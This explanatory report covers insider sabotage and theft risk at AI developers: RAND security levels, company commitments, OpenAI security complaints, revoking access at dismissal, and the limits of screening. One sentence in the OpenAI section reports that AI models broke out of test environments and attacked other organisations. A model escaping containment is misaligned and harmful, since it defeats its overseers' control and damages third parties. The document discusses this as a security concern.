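RAND's 2024 report is the best-known attempt to determine how much security an AI developer needs. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 employees of leading AI companies but only two specialists in insider threats. They defined five security levels by the attackers a system should be able to resist, and each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

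| Level | Attackers | Measures that bear on insiders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Least privilege, one account per person, access logs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Logs that nobody can edit, but insiders are outside the threat model |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders, including disgruntled employees | Caps on access, two-person approval of sensitive code, an insider threat programme |
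| 4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations | A stronger insider programme and occasional tests of employees' integrity |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Supervised physical access for everyone |

RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks to a company at security level 2, so the difference between levels 2 and 3 matters most for limiting the damage a resentful engineer can do. At level 3, nobody has permanent access to the most sensitive systems. At least two people must approve each update to sensitive code, and there must be no way to override or bypass this rule. xAI's review of prompt changes would not have met that requirement, since an employee reportedly bypassed it in May 2025.

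Level 3 also caps how many people can have each kind of access. Up to 100 may run their own code on the weights through a system that limits how much data comes out. Up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies. Employees with access to the weights go through extensive screening every six months. The company also gives outside testers an employee's login so they can see how much damage an insider could do.

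The output limit protects a model against theft but not against deletion, because an engineer can erase the model while sending out almost no data. RAND suggests that a researcher might receive one gigabyte of output a month. At that rate, copying a one-terabyte model would take 1,000 months. RAND advises companies to assume that a thief could make do with a tenth of the data or less, but even a tenth would take more than eight years to copy.

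RAND deliberately limited its report to the theft or copying of weights, though it acknowledges that protecting models from tampering and keeping them available are also important. Many of the report's access limits would also hinder a saboteur, but its security levels do not measure how well.

Some protections against theft make sabotage easier. At level 3, the weights exist in only a few central places and employees cannot make extra copies. This makes the weights harder to steal, but it also means fewer copies would survive a deletion. At level 5, RAND rules out any alternative way of retrieving a lost encryption key, so anyone who destroyed the key would do permanent damage. A company worried about both theft and sabotage needs backups that very few people can read and that no one person can erase.

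### What researchers have added since

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) adapted the five levels to protect research ideas, such as a more efficient way to train a model. Ideas are harder to guard than weights because they exist in code, documents, conversations and people's memories. The main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means dividing sensitive work into sections and giving people access only to the sections they need.

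At level 2, staff informally limit sensitive research to the relevant teams. Level 3 adds formal compartments and gives staff privileged access only when they need it. At level 4, two people must be present or consent before anyone reaches the most sensitive material, and the operating system keeps even privileged users out of other compartments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also recommend compulsory holidays and job rotation at level 4, because irregularities can surface when the usual person is away.

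This second report is also about secrets getting out. Banerjee and Aarne point out that nobody has produced an equivalent framework for tampering, with its own list of threats, levels and concrete advice. They want NIST, the US standards agency, to write voluntary guidance covering a model's whole development, and they want government teams to test AI companies' defences by attacking them. They recommend access controls, logs that insiders cannot alter and insider threat programmes, but these are not yet a standard that a company could claim to meet.

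Current practice may fall well short of the higher levels. Acharya and Delaney argue in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* that the industry's security is probably too weak to stop sophisticated attackers from stealing, misusing or sabotaging internal models. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, says that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their laptops, but expects this to become less common. RAND's rules forbid the practice from level 2 upwards.

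Outside testers count as insiders because they have authorised access. According to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*, the British defence think tank RUSI found no common rules for granting testers access to advanced models or for revoking it. RUSI considered permission to change a model's internals especially dangerous, because someone could use it to corrupt the model without setting off an alert. Most tests only require sending the model questions, so a company can often withhold permission to change its internals.

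### What the developers say they do

Anthropic introduced stricter protections in May 2025 with its Claude Opus 4 model. It described more than 100 security controls, including two-person authorisation for access to model weights and limits on how fast data can leave its systems. But the security standard behind them did not cover threats from sophisticated insiders, which Anthropic defined in 2025 as people who had standing access to systems that process the weights, or who could request temporary access.

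That exclusion covered many of the engineers who could do the most harm, so Anthropic could meet its own standard without showing that it could stop them. The company still had some defence against them, because two-person authorisation applies to trusted staff as well.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) recommended security in line with RAND's level 2 for models that could give significant help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, level 3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and level 4 for models that could automate it. RAND's level 2 doesn't cover insiders, so Google could follow the recommendation for the first group without protecting those models from a disgruntled employee. The recommendations were minimums, and Google may do more.

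OpenAI described its internal access system in June 2024. Staff needed approval from more than one person to reach sensitive resources such as model weights, and the company could set permissions to expire. OpenAI's *Security on the path to AGI* describes security measures built into its infrastructure and models, but the description is too general for an outsider to work out what any one engineer could delete.

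All three companies' commitments are self-reported and mainly concern preventing the theft of model weights. An outsider cannot tell from them whether one administrator could erase a model and its backups. A company could disclose this without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

### Years of warnings at OpenAI

In November 2026, The Indian Express published a Reuters story about security complaints inside OpenAI, based mainly on five unnamed people familiar with the matter. Some employees had begun raising concerns before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022. They took these to senior leaders and the board, and some came away believing that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security.

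Employees complained about OpenAI keeping most of its code in a single repository, where anyone with access could read technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have discouraged intruders, but AI agents can now search it. Employees also worried about research documents on the code-hosting service GitHub and the chat program Slack.

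Three of the sources also reported that researchers often modified internal tools, including the isolated environments where they test new models, and that the changes were not always checked for security flaws.

OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. It said that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, that its shared repository does not contain model weights, and that it now reviews its internal tools regularly. According to one of the sources, the executive Thibault Sottiaux moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to work on security infrastructure in August 2026. The story does not give the number of people.

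The complaint about reading code is mainly about spying. An engineer who can read another team's code can find its weak points, but she cannot damage it unless she can also change it or the systems that run it. The unchecked changes to testing tools are more relevant to sabotage, because they suggest that one person could alter something others relied on without a second person's review.

*OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) describes a similar tension over speed. It reports that two employees told executives the company was not monitoring its tests of new models properly. The executives answered that the tests had to move quickly so the models could come out on time. The employees were warning about the behaviour of AI models rather than resentful staff, and models later broke out of their test environments and attacked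 other organisations. But better monitoring would also make it harder for people to misuse the test environments.

In 2023, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI researcher, wrote a memo warning that China could infiltrate the company, and shared it with some board members after a hacker got into its internal messages. OpenAI later fired him. He said this came after he raised security concerns with the board, but OpenAI denied it (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*). Like Han Bing at Lianjia, he felt his employer had not listened to his security warnings, but nobody has accused him of sabotage.

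In early November 2026, as Reuters prepared its story, OpenAI announced another round of security work. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026) quotes the company's post, in which OpenAI invited a security firm, Cathedral Systems, to test its defences and offered outside researchers up to $172,000 for exceptional findings. Such testing is good at finding weaknesses an intruder could use, but it helps against insiders only if the testers also start with an employee's access, as RAND recommends.

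### The recording device in the conference room

In October 2026, US federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, over a hidden recording device. He has been charged with intercepting conversations or trying to. Prosecutors allege spying, and the published allegations do not describe revenge. The account below comes from the complaint against him and from OpenAI.

OpenAI staff found the device around 30 September, hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. According to Hindustan Times' *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device* (2026), cameras had recorded Alfozan near the room many times, although he was not authorized to enter it or attend meetings there. The News International's *FBI arrests OpenAI engineer accused of planting hidden recording device in office* reports that investigators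 later found a similar device in his bag.

Reuters also reported that he allegedly used an internal AI tool to look for documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia, and that he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI company. His lawyers did not respond to Reuters.

OpenAI dismissed him after it found the device, so the dismissal could not have been his motive. The company said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data, according to Geo News' *FBI arrests Saudi national working at OpenAI over covert recording device* (2026).

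If the allegations are true, strict controls on the weights would not have stopped him, because he was trying to get conversations. The internal AI tool is more relevant to access control, because a tool that searches company documents for employees needs to enforce each person's permissions, or it will retrieve material they could not have opened themselves.

### What tight control costs

The main objection to these measures is that they slow research. If Mara's run fails at three in the morning and she has to wait half an hour for a second person before repairing it, the idle chips cost $10,000. Companies often deal with this by allowing emergency access, which lets one person act immediately but alerts others and requires a review afterwards. A saboteur can use emergency access too, so it must not allow anyone to erase backups.

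Routine delays from access requests can add up. If 300 engineers each lose half an hour a week to them, the company loses 150 working hours a week, nearly the working time of four full-time engineers. These numbers are invented, but a company could easily collect real ones from its request system.

The RAND reports rely on expert opinion rather than measurements to assess the drawbacks of limiting access to model weights. Some of the experts interviewed in 2024 insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens. Others said this was unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. RAND proposes letting people use the weights through restricted software, so that fewer need direct access. But it acknowledges that popular tools for finding faults in models and studying how they work require full access, so researchers would have to change or replace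 them.

Two years later, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts disagreed less about the facts than about whether the protection was worth the expense. Those who wanted strong controls generally accepted that they were expensive, and those who stressed the expense generally accepted the need for security. They expect the restrictions to become noticeable at level 3, the first level meant to cope with insiders. By level 5, the measures include on-site living quarters and bans on remote work.

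Tight control can also damage the open discussion that AI research inherited from universities. According to the Reuters story, OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to preserve that openness because it attracts staff and helps people develop ideas. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, described the incentives of AI companies' leaders when he wrote that they "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so intense. Competitors under the same pressure may all end up with weaker protection than they would choose if they decided together.

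Letting many engineers read a piece of code also has some security value, because more of them can notice that something is wrong with it. If just three people can see it, a saboteur among them has only two colleagues to fool. Restricting access therefore protects secrets but makes sabotage somewhat harder to detect.

Tight control is much harder to justify for reading than for deleting. A company that mainly fears sabotage can let researchers read most code and discuss most ideas, while requiring a second person to approve deletions and changes to shared training software. Researchers delete checkpoints and alter shared systems far less often than they read code, so these restrictions interrupt less of their work. A company that also fears spies has to restrict reading, which causes most of the disruption to research.

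### When the job requires the access

Access control keeps engineers out of systems they do not need, but it cannot stop them from misusing the access their work requires. Engineers have to write training examples, choose the settings for a run and decide which results to trust. An engineer can do any of these badly on purpose, and it will look like ordinary work in the logs.

Suppose Mara chooses a setting, as she is permitted to do, that makes the model learn slightly less well. A colleague approves the change because her explanation sounds reasonable. If the training run goes badly, the log will show what she did and who approved it, but not whether she made an honest mistake. Two-person approval depends on the second person's understanding, and on specialised research there may be nobody else who understands the work as well as she does.

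Someone has to administer the approval system, the logs and the backup accounts, and the people who do are harder to restrict. A company can divide those jobs so that no one holds them all, but two administrators working together could still get around a rule that requires two people. Requiring three would make this less likely but would slow the response to every emergency.

Even under strict rules, a company has to trust some of its staff. RAND's level 3 cap still lets up to 20 people copy the weights. Brandon Pugh, a policy specialist at the R Street Institute, an American think tank, told Axios that guarding against every insider is nearly impossible. To catch misuse by people who need their access, a company has to rely more on colleagues who understand the work, independent repeats of important results and some monitoring of what staff do.

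## How should access be ended when an engineer is dismissed?

An employer should end a dismissed engineer's access at about the moment she learns of the decision. This includes access through any keys, passwords and programs that are not under her name. Disabling her own login takes seconds, but finding the other means of access can take days, so the employer has to do most of the work before telling her.

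Advice on ending a dismissed engineer's access rests on past incidents and professional judgement rather than experiments. The Security Industry Association's guide *Employment Separation Termination Strategies* (2023) mentions "the absence of formal research into safe separations".

### Before, during and after the meeting

The Interagency Security Committee's *Managing Risk of Adverse/Involuntary Employee Separations* (2024), a US government guide published by CISA, recommends that a small group plan a risky dismissal. The group includes human resources, the manager, lawyers, security staff and, if available, a psychologist, and it shares information only with people who need it. It considers why the person is leaving, what they can access and how they have reacted to discipline before. It then tells the IT department the exact time of the dismissal meeting.

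A company must choose its IT contact carefully, because the administrator who normally closes accounts may be a friend of the engineer being dismissed, or may be that engineer. In either case, someone else needs the same permissions and a complete list of what the engineer can access. That person should also confirm that there is a working backup the engineer can't access, and check the engineer's scheduled jobs and recent code changes, because Davis Lu's logic bomb ran when Eaton closed his account.

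At least two people hold the dismissal meeting in private while a colleague in IT closes the engineer's accounts. The committee advises them to give the reason clearly, avoid arguing and put the details of pay and benefits in writing, since someone who has just lost a job may not take in much. They collect her laptop, badge and any device that generates login codes. If she works from home, the company has to lock the laptop remotely and arrange its return.

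NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of security rules for US federal agencies, has a similar list. Its rule on dismissals, as reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *PS-04 Personnel Termination*, also requires the organisation to keep its own access to whatever the person controlled. If only one engineer knows the password to a storage account, closing her login could also lock out her employer.

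NIST lets each organisation decide how quickly to disable access, and the limits vary widely. A Texas university allows 72 hours from the last day, according to TAMU-CC's *PS-4 Personnel Termination*. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, allows one hour, according to myctrl.tools' *PS-4 Personnel Termination*. The Interagency Security Committee allows one hour after notification for people dismissed for misconduct or poor performance, four hours for a layoff and 18 hours for a retirement or an ordinary resignation.

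Even an hour of continued access is too long for an angry administrator, as prosecutors say Muneeb Akhter deleted about 96 databases in roughly the hour after his firing. The deadlines in the committee's checklists are therefore better treated as outer limits than as targets. In its main text, the committee says that access should end close to the time of the meeting in risky cases. NIST goes further and suggests that organisations sometimes consider disabling accounts before they tell the person.

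After the meeting, human resources should tell colleagues that the engineer has left, without giving the reason. Gardner and colleagues point out that colleagues who don't know she has left may share confidential information with her or let her back into the building. They also recommend reviewing her online activity for at least 30 days before and after the dismissal, or 90 days if the records exist.

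Kandula Nagaraju first returned to NCS's test system in January, more than six weeks after his last day, so a 30-day review would have missed him. A 90-day review could have caught his early visits, but only if it covered the administrator login he used as well as his own account.

Employers need a similar routine for resignations. Gardner and colleagues describe a systems administrator who reported a security flaw in his company's email service, saw nothing done about it and resigned. Six months later he told 5,600 of the company's customers about the flaw, using an email account the company had left open. The messages crashed the company's servers, and it went out of business soon after.

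### What a disabled login leaves open

Disabling an account prevents new logins, but it may not end an open session. When an engineer logs in to a website or a remote machine, the service typically gives her a temporary pass so she does not have to enter her password for every action. Some services accept that pass until it expires, even after the account is disabled, so someone has to end those sessions separately.

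Engineers also use credentials that work without the main login. A key file on a laptop can let an engineer connect to the computing cluster, and a cloud token lets a program start machines or read storage on the engineer's behalf. Some tokens expire within an hour, while others last until somebody cancels them. Copies of these keys and tokens may remain on a home computer or personal phone even after the company collects its laptop.

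Gardner and colleagues recommend changing the passwords of shared accounts, service accounts, test accounts and network equipment when a person with privileged access leaves. They describe an IT director who, about a month after he was dismissed, used his old administrator password to delete roughly 1,000 files from his former employer's web server. An outside company in another state hosted the server, and an employer that checks only its own machines could easily overlook an account there.

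Scheduled jobs keep running after the engineer who set them up is dismissed. A nightly job that deletes temporary files, for example, will still use the last list of folders she gave it. If the job runs under her personal account, disabling the account may stop it, and the storage may fill up a week later. Someone therefore has to read each job and decide whether to stop it or move it to a new owner.

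AI agents are programs that use a model to carry out tasks such as editing code or launching experiments. An agent that an engineer has authorized to act for her can keep working after she is dismissed. If she controls it through a personal account, she may also be able to send it new instructions. The company has to stop the agent, cancel its access token and check any unfinished work.

Official advice on such agents seems limited. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the AI material CISA added to its insider threat guide in September 2026 covers the use of AI to manipulate or deceive people, but not AI's wider role in insider incidents.

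### Mara's last afternoon

Suppose Mara, the invented engineer from earlier sections, learns at 3 p.m. on a Thursday that her company is dismissing her. The IT department works quickly but misses one item.

| Means of access | When it stops working | Time open after 3 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Staff login, email and chat | 3:00 p.m. | None |
| Open sessions | 3:05 p.m. | 5 minutes |
| Company laptop | 3:15 p.m. | 15 minutes |
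| Key to the computing cluster | 3:20 p.m. | 20 minutes |
| Work apps on her own phone | 3:30 p.m. | 30 minutes |
| Cloud token saved on her home computer | 4:00 p.m. | 1 hour |
| Token for her AI coding agent | 4:10 p.m. | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| Shared password for the experiment records | 4:30 p.m. | 1 hour 30 minutes |
| Nightly job that deletes temporary files | 5:00 p.m. | 2 hours |
| Service account that saves checkpoints | 3:00 p.m., 40 days later | 960 hours |

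The company's exposure is the time from when she learns of the dismissal to when her last means of access stops working:

exposure = latest revocation time − time she learns of the dismissal

The service account lengthens the exposure from two hours to 960. The company could truthfully report that it closed 90% of her access within two hours, but that figure would leave out nearly all of the risk. Closing the other nine items instantly would not shorten the exposure.

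The company missed the account because it searched for Mara's name, and she had named the account after the project. She had set it up a year and a half earlier and copied its key to her home computer while testing it. Another engineer found the key 40 days after Mara's dismissal, while moving the project to new storage.

A company can avoid this by giving every service account a named owner and recording who has seen each key. To replace a key without stopping the training run, staff create a new one, install it, check that the run can still save a checkpoint and only then cancel the old one. If the company replaces all such keys every 30 days, a forgotten key will work for at most 30 days. Routine replacement also avoids warning an engineer of a coming dismissal.

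The harm Mara could do in those 40 days depends on the account's permissions. Under the limits described in the previous section, she could not use it to delete the checkpoints, but she might still add a false one, which the training run could load after a crash. If the account had full control of the storage, she could delete everything in it.

The exposure can also begin before the meeting. If Mara sees an invitation from human resources at 11 a.m. and guesses what it means, she has four hours with all ten items still working. Some employers therefore send the invitation only minutes beforehand. This protects the systems but makes the dismissal more of a shock.

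### Immediate cut-off or a notice period

Cutting off access at once suits the security department best, but it creates problems for the engineer and her colleagues. An engineer who has worked somewhere for years may find it humiliating to have a guard watch her pack. She also cannot finish her notes or explain which of her experiments are still running, and her colleagues may spend weeks finding out. If the company dismissed her to save money, she may feel accused of something she has not done.

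A notice period lets a dismissed engineer hand over her work and say goodbye, but it also gives her time to copy or damage files. Intel alleges that this happened with Jinfeng Luo, a software engineer who had worked there since 2014. The company told him on 7 July that his job would end on 31 July.

According to ITPro's *Laid off Intel engineer accused of stealing 18,000 files*, Intel says Luo first tried to copy a file from his work laptop to an external hard drive, but the company's controls blocked him. Five days later he succeeded in copying to a network storage device. Over the next four days he allegedly took nearly 18,000 files, some of them marked "top secret". Intel noticed the transfer and began investigating.

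Intel sued him on 31 October 2025 for at least $250,000, according to Security Boulevard's *Intel Sues Ex-Employee It Claims Stole 18,000 Company Files* (2025). Intel says he did not respond to its emails, letters or calls, and he had not publicly answered the allegations when ITPro reported them. ITPro links the notice to the 2025 layoffs, but Hackread's *Intel Sues Ex-Engineer for Stealing 18,000 'Top Secret' Files* dates it to July 2024.

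The accusation is theft, not sabotage, but an engineer with the same 24 days and permission to delete files could have destroyed them. If Intel's account is right, the blocked attempt was a warning five days before the copying began. An employer that gives notice to someone with valuable access should close the account the day such an attempt occurs.

Garden leave is a compromise in which the engineer is paid until the end of her notice period but cannot use the company's systems. She can still explain her work in a meeting or a call while a colleague operates the computer. She may resent the lockout, but she has time to look for a job and less reason to worry about rent.

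However, the company has to enforce the lockout. The Interagency Security Committee describes a US government employee who downloaded and deleted security files in July 2022. While on administrative leave, the employee tried to get back into the network by asking for an exception to the username and password rules. Staff refused, but a help desk that did not know about the leave might have granted the exception.

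Two months of garden leave also costs $40,000 for an engineer paid $240,000 a year. In the worst case from the invented training run, a deletion destroyed $24 million of computing, so the leave would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of that loss by at least one in 600. The 2005 case study suggested that fewer than one dismissal in 5,000 leads to sabotage. At that rate, the expected loss is less than $4,800, so the leave is not worth $40,000 as protection against sabotage alone.

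The rate is probably higher for engineers with privileged access, and garden leave also reduces the risk of theft. But based on these sums, garden leave seems worth paying for only when the engineer could do very expensive damage, or when the law or a contract requires the employer to pay for the notice period anyway. For other engineers, the employer can remove permission to delete files and change shared systems on the first day of notice, and leave them email and read access to their own project.

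NIST requires stronger grounds for acting before any dismissal. Its rule on high-risk individuals, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, covers people who "reliable evidence" suggests intend to use their access to cause harm. A manager's dislike of an employee would not meet that standard.

### Reducing the grievance

Security staff cannot close every route back into a company, so it also helps to give the dismissed engineer less reason to look for one. The earlier studies of pay cuts and dismissed workers suggest that clear explanations and respectful treatment help, though none of them measured sabotage.

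The Interagency Security Committee recommends thanking the person for her work where appropriate, listening to her side and extending benefits where possible. If she returns to collect her belongings, the employer should choose a time that preserves her dignity and have somebody go with her. Security Magazine recommends "softeners" for people who have lost their jobs, alongside monitoring after they leave. Severance pay can ease worries about money, and paying it in instalments leaves the former employee with payments she could still lose.

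An appeal process may help dismissed engineers who think the employer has its facts wrong. *Reducing Insider Risk Through Positive Deterrence*, an article about CERT's research, recommends pairing punishments with a confidential grievance procedure. It also advises investigators to look for evidence of innocence as well as guilt. An appeal need not delay ending an engineer's access, because the company can disable her accounts instead of deleting them and restore them if she wins.

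CERT made the most direct attempt to test whether supportive employers suffer less insider misconduct. In *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats*, Moore, Perl and colleagues (2016) studied "positive incentives", management practices that encourage people to act in the employer's interest instead of forcing them to. These include fair pay, flexible hours, useful feedback and help with personal problems.

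The researchers began with three cases of deliberate harm by disgruntled insiders and scored each person's attitudes from −2 to +2. All three insiders felt unsupported by their organisation, but only two were disengaged from their work and only one got on badly with colleagues. As the researchers say, three cases are too few to generalise from. Two of them also involved betraying the person's country, which is very different from a dispute over a dismissal.

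They then surveyed members of an information-sharing group for people who run insider threat programmes. Each respondent estimated how supported the staff of one organisation felt, how fairly it treated them and how often they committed various kinds of computer misconduct. Of 25 responses, 23 were usable.

On five-point scales, each extra point in an organisation's support score was associated with a drop of about 1.04 points in the frequency of misconduct (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 2.71). For fairness, the drop was 0.35 points (0.12 to 0.78). Both results are statistically significant, but the intervals are wide because the sample was so small.

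The survey has weaknesses that a larger sample would not fix. Each respondent estimated both support and misconduct, so someone with a low opinion of the employer might rate both badly. Frequent misconduct could also make managers harsher, which would reverse cause and effect. Only 22% of the 23 respondents answered every question, and the researchers filled the gaps statistically. They recruited through personal contacts and warn that their results do not apply to organisations in general.

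They also built a computer simulation of an organisation with about 1,000 employees. It produced about six insider incidents in 20 years, and half as many when employees became dissatisfied 50% more slowly and recovered 50% faster. The number of incidents depended heavily on the assumption that 0.2% of disgruntled employees attack each year. The simulation illustrates how better management could reduce incidents, but it is not evidence that any employer has achieved this.

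All of this research concerns working conditions over months or years. If Mara has felt ignored since the spring, a polite meeting in October may do little to change how she feels. Respectful treatment is still worthwhile because it is decent and takes little effort, but an employer should not leave an account open just because the meeting went well.

### Layoffs, contractors and transfers

A mass layoff can leave a company with too much access to close by hand in time. If it lays off 500 engineers who each have ten means of access, it has 5,000 to close. At five minutes each, the work takes about 417 hours, and more than 100 people would have to share it to meet the committee's four-hour limit. A company that plans a large layoff therefore needs software that can close most accounts automatically, which works only if its records are accurate.

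Closing the most powerful accounts first reduces the danger, but some engineers may then learn from a failed login that they have lost their jobs. A company can avoid this by telling people with privileged access first, in small groups, and closing their accounts as they hear the news. The remaining staff keep their access, however, and may resent what happened to their colleagues.

Contractors' departures are easier to miss because another company employs them. The Interagency Security Committee recommends that contracts require the contractor's employer to report departures within a set time. It describes a contract company that dismissed a worker and notified its government client just before a holiday weekend. The client passed the news on, but its badge office did not see the message until the following week. Over the weekend the worker entered a government building, took restricted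 documents and left a threatening letter for the contract company's managers.

An expiry date on each contractor's account gives some protection when notice of a dismissal arrives late. If accounts last 30 days unless a manager renews them, a forgotten one closes by itself. AI companies could do the same for outside testers and the people they hire to write training data. The help desk also needs a way to confirm callers' identities, since Maxwell Schultz got back into his former client's network by posing as another contractor.

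Companies seldom make the same checks when an engineer changes teams, because nobody is leaving. NIST's *PS-5 Personnel Transfer* requires organisations to change a person's access to match the new role. But managers have a strong reason to add the new access on the first day and little reason to remove the old, so an engineer who has worked on three teams may be able to delete the files of all three. The old login that Wang used in Beijing had been left active after a transfer. A company can set the old access to expire after a few weeks, which leaves time for the handover.

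The committee rates a transfer to another organisation as low risk if the employee initiated it and moderate risk if the employer did. The same distinction probably matters for moves within a company, because an imposed transfer can feel like a demotion and the engineer stays at the company with a valid login.

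## Can an employer tell in advance who will turn to sabotage?

Employers cannot reliably identify a future saboteur, mainly because saboteurs are so rare that nearly every warning sign fits far more harmless people than saboteurs. An employer can check applicants' backgrounds, ask managers and colleagues to report worrying behaviour, or use software that flags unusual activity on its systems. Researchers have tested the software mostly on simulated data, and the evidence on vetting and monitoring comes from places such as a government contractor, restaurants and a call centre, with almost none from AI companies.

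### One saboteur among 10,000 staff

Suppose a company has 10,000 staff, one of whom will commit sabotage in the coming year. It buys a detector that catches 90% of future saboteurs and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else. The detector will flag about 100 of the 9,999 harmless employees, and it has a 90% chance of flagging the saboteur:

chance that a flag is right = 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 99.99) ≈ 0.9%

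If each flag takes ten hours to investigate, the company will spend about 1,000 hours on innocent people to find at most one guilty one. If the detector makes a fresh set of errors every month, there could be 1,200 false flags a year. For even half the flags to be right, the detector could wrongly flag at most about one harmless person in 11,000.

The company can do much better by examining fewer people. Suppose 40 people with privileged access leave during the year, and the company runs the same detector only on their activity around their departure.

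| Who the company examines | Expected saboteurs | Correct flags | False flags | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 staff | 1 | 0.9 | 100 | 0.9% |
| 40 leavers, if the saboteur is certainly one of them | 1 | 0.9 | 0.39 | 70% |
| 40 leavers, if there is an even chance that the saboteur is one of them | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.4 | 53% |
| 40 leavers, if one such leaver in 500 commits sabotage | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.4 | 15% |

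The detector is equally accurate for leavers and other employees, but its flags on leavers are right more often because there are so few innocent leavers to flag by mistake. Even at the rate in the last row, which is ten times the upper limit the 2005 case study suggested for dismissals in general, about six flags in seven are wrong. But that means only one false flag every two and a half years, and the company would respond first by confirming that the leaver's accounts are closed, which it should do anyway.

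A search limited to departing employees misses people who are staying. Han Bing at Lianjia and Tian Keyu at ByteDance both still worked for the companies when they interfered with their systems.

### Why industry surveys do not supply the missing rate

To do this calculation with real figures, an employer would need to know how often people with privileged access commit sabotage. Security vendors publish many surveys of "insider incidents", but these are weak evidence because the vendors sell protection against insiders and benefit from alarming results. The managers who respond may also be the ones who already worry about the problem.

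The surveys also tend to count much more than sabotage. An insider incident can be a lost laptop, an email sent to the wrong customer or a password that an outsider stole. The often-quoted figure of 82% of data breaches in Verizon's 2022 report, for example, covers careless and unintentional behaviour by employees.

Many surveys report the share of organisations that had at least one incident, which can be high even when very few employees cause one. If each employee had a one in 10,000 chance of causing an incident in a given year, about 63% of companies with 10,000 staff would have at least one that year.

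Academic papers also cite vendor figures. *Chimera* (2025), a paper on simulating insider attacks, cites industry reports that only 36% of organisations have comprehensive systems for monitoring insiders. One of the reports comes from Gurucul, which sells such systems. The figure doesn't measure how many saboteurs organisations employ.

### What background checks find and miss

Opexus checked the Akhter twins' backgrounds before hiring them in 2023 and 2024. It told CyberScoop that its checks went back seven years, in line with normal government and industry practice. The twins had pleaded guilty in 2015, just outside that period. But news outlets had covered the case widely, and an internet search for either name would have found it. Muneeb's prison sentence of more than three years should also have left a gap in his recent work history.

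Opexus now checks the past ten years. That would have found the twins' convictions when it hired them, but a ten-year check in late 2026 would also miss a conviction from 2015. Any fixed period has this problem, although an employer that looks back indefinitely may reject people for offences that are no longer a good guide to how they will behave.

The timing of the checks also mattered. Sohaib said in an interview reported by Claims Journal that Opexus had hired him on a "contingency basis", with the understanding that the security clearances he needed would come through. If so, he started work before the more thorough checks were complete. By the time a government agency discovered the convictions, both brothers had access to software for managing government audits and handling public records requests, according to FEDagent's *Contractors background checks under scrutiny after massive breach*.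 If Opexus had found the convictions before hiring the twins, they would not have had that access or a job to be dismissed from.

Background checks can also wrongly count against honest applicants. The CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, found that one large screening company, GIS, had attached criminal records to the wrong people and reported minor offences as serious ones. GIS did not require employers to supply middle names, so people with common names were hard to tell apart. Between 2010 and 2014, nearly 70% of the disputes people filed with GIS over their criminal history led to a change in the report. That isn't the error rate for all GIS reports, because people with accurate reports had little reason to dispute them.

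*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI companies run much deeper checks, modelled on those the US government uses for security clearances. Government investigators look at a person's finances, foreign contacts and travel, substance use, mental health treatment, past jobs and social media. They take fingerprints and sometimes use a polygraph, and an applicant who lies may face legal penalties. AI companies could put some staff through the full clearance process or borrow only parts of it. The paper also recommends repeating the checks periodically, and whenever a person's access to sensitive information changes significantly.

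The proposal came out of interviews and a workshop with 14 experts. They ranked such checks tenth among AI security priorities for cost-effectiveness and outside the top ten for importance. Several of the paper's contributors work for companies that sell AI security services. The paper discloses this and says independent reviewers examined its recommendations for bias. The conflicts of interest it describes mostly concern security testing, auditing and AI agents, so they seem less of a problem for the advice on vetting.

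The proposal is mainly about spies, which is a bigger weakness for preventing sabotage. Its examples are North Korean workers who got American technology jobs with stolen identities and a former Google engineer who took trade secrets for the benefit of China. Debts and foreign contacts may show who is open to bribery or pressure, but they do little to predict who will resent a demotion five years later. Davis Lu had worked at Eaton for about 11 years before the reorganisation that preceded his sabotage. Repeated checks might pick up a new debt or a drinking problem, but they can miss an engineer's anger at her manager if her finances are in order.

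Checks on foreign contacts would fall most heavily on researchers who were born abroad or have family there. US security clearances are generally open only to citizens, so a company that required them could exclude many of its staff. Nothing in the sabotage studies suggests that foreign nationals are more likely to take revenge on an employer. Questions about mental health seriously intrude on privacy and may discourage people from getting treatment that would help them cope with losing a job. Gekker and colleagues accept that excessive restrictions could slow research and put off talented applicants.

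An AI company can limit these harms by vetting people in proportion to what they can destroy. It could check the few administrators who control the backups more closely than the hundreds of researchers who cannot delete anything important.

### What colleagues notice

Managers and colleagues see things that no check before hiring could reveal, such as how an engineer reacts to a bad review. In the 2005 case study, 80% of the saboteurs had behaved in a way that worried somebody. But suppose 10% of harmless staff also cause such worry each year, which seems a modest guess for behaviour that includes lateness and arguments. If a company of 10,000 with one saboteur investigated everyone who worried a colleague, it would investigate about 1,000 innocent people a year, and only about one investigation in 1,250 would be of the saboteur.

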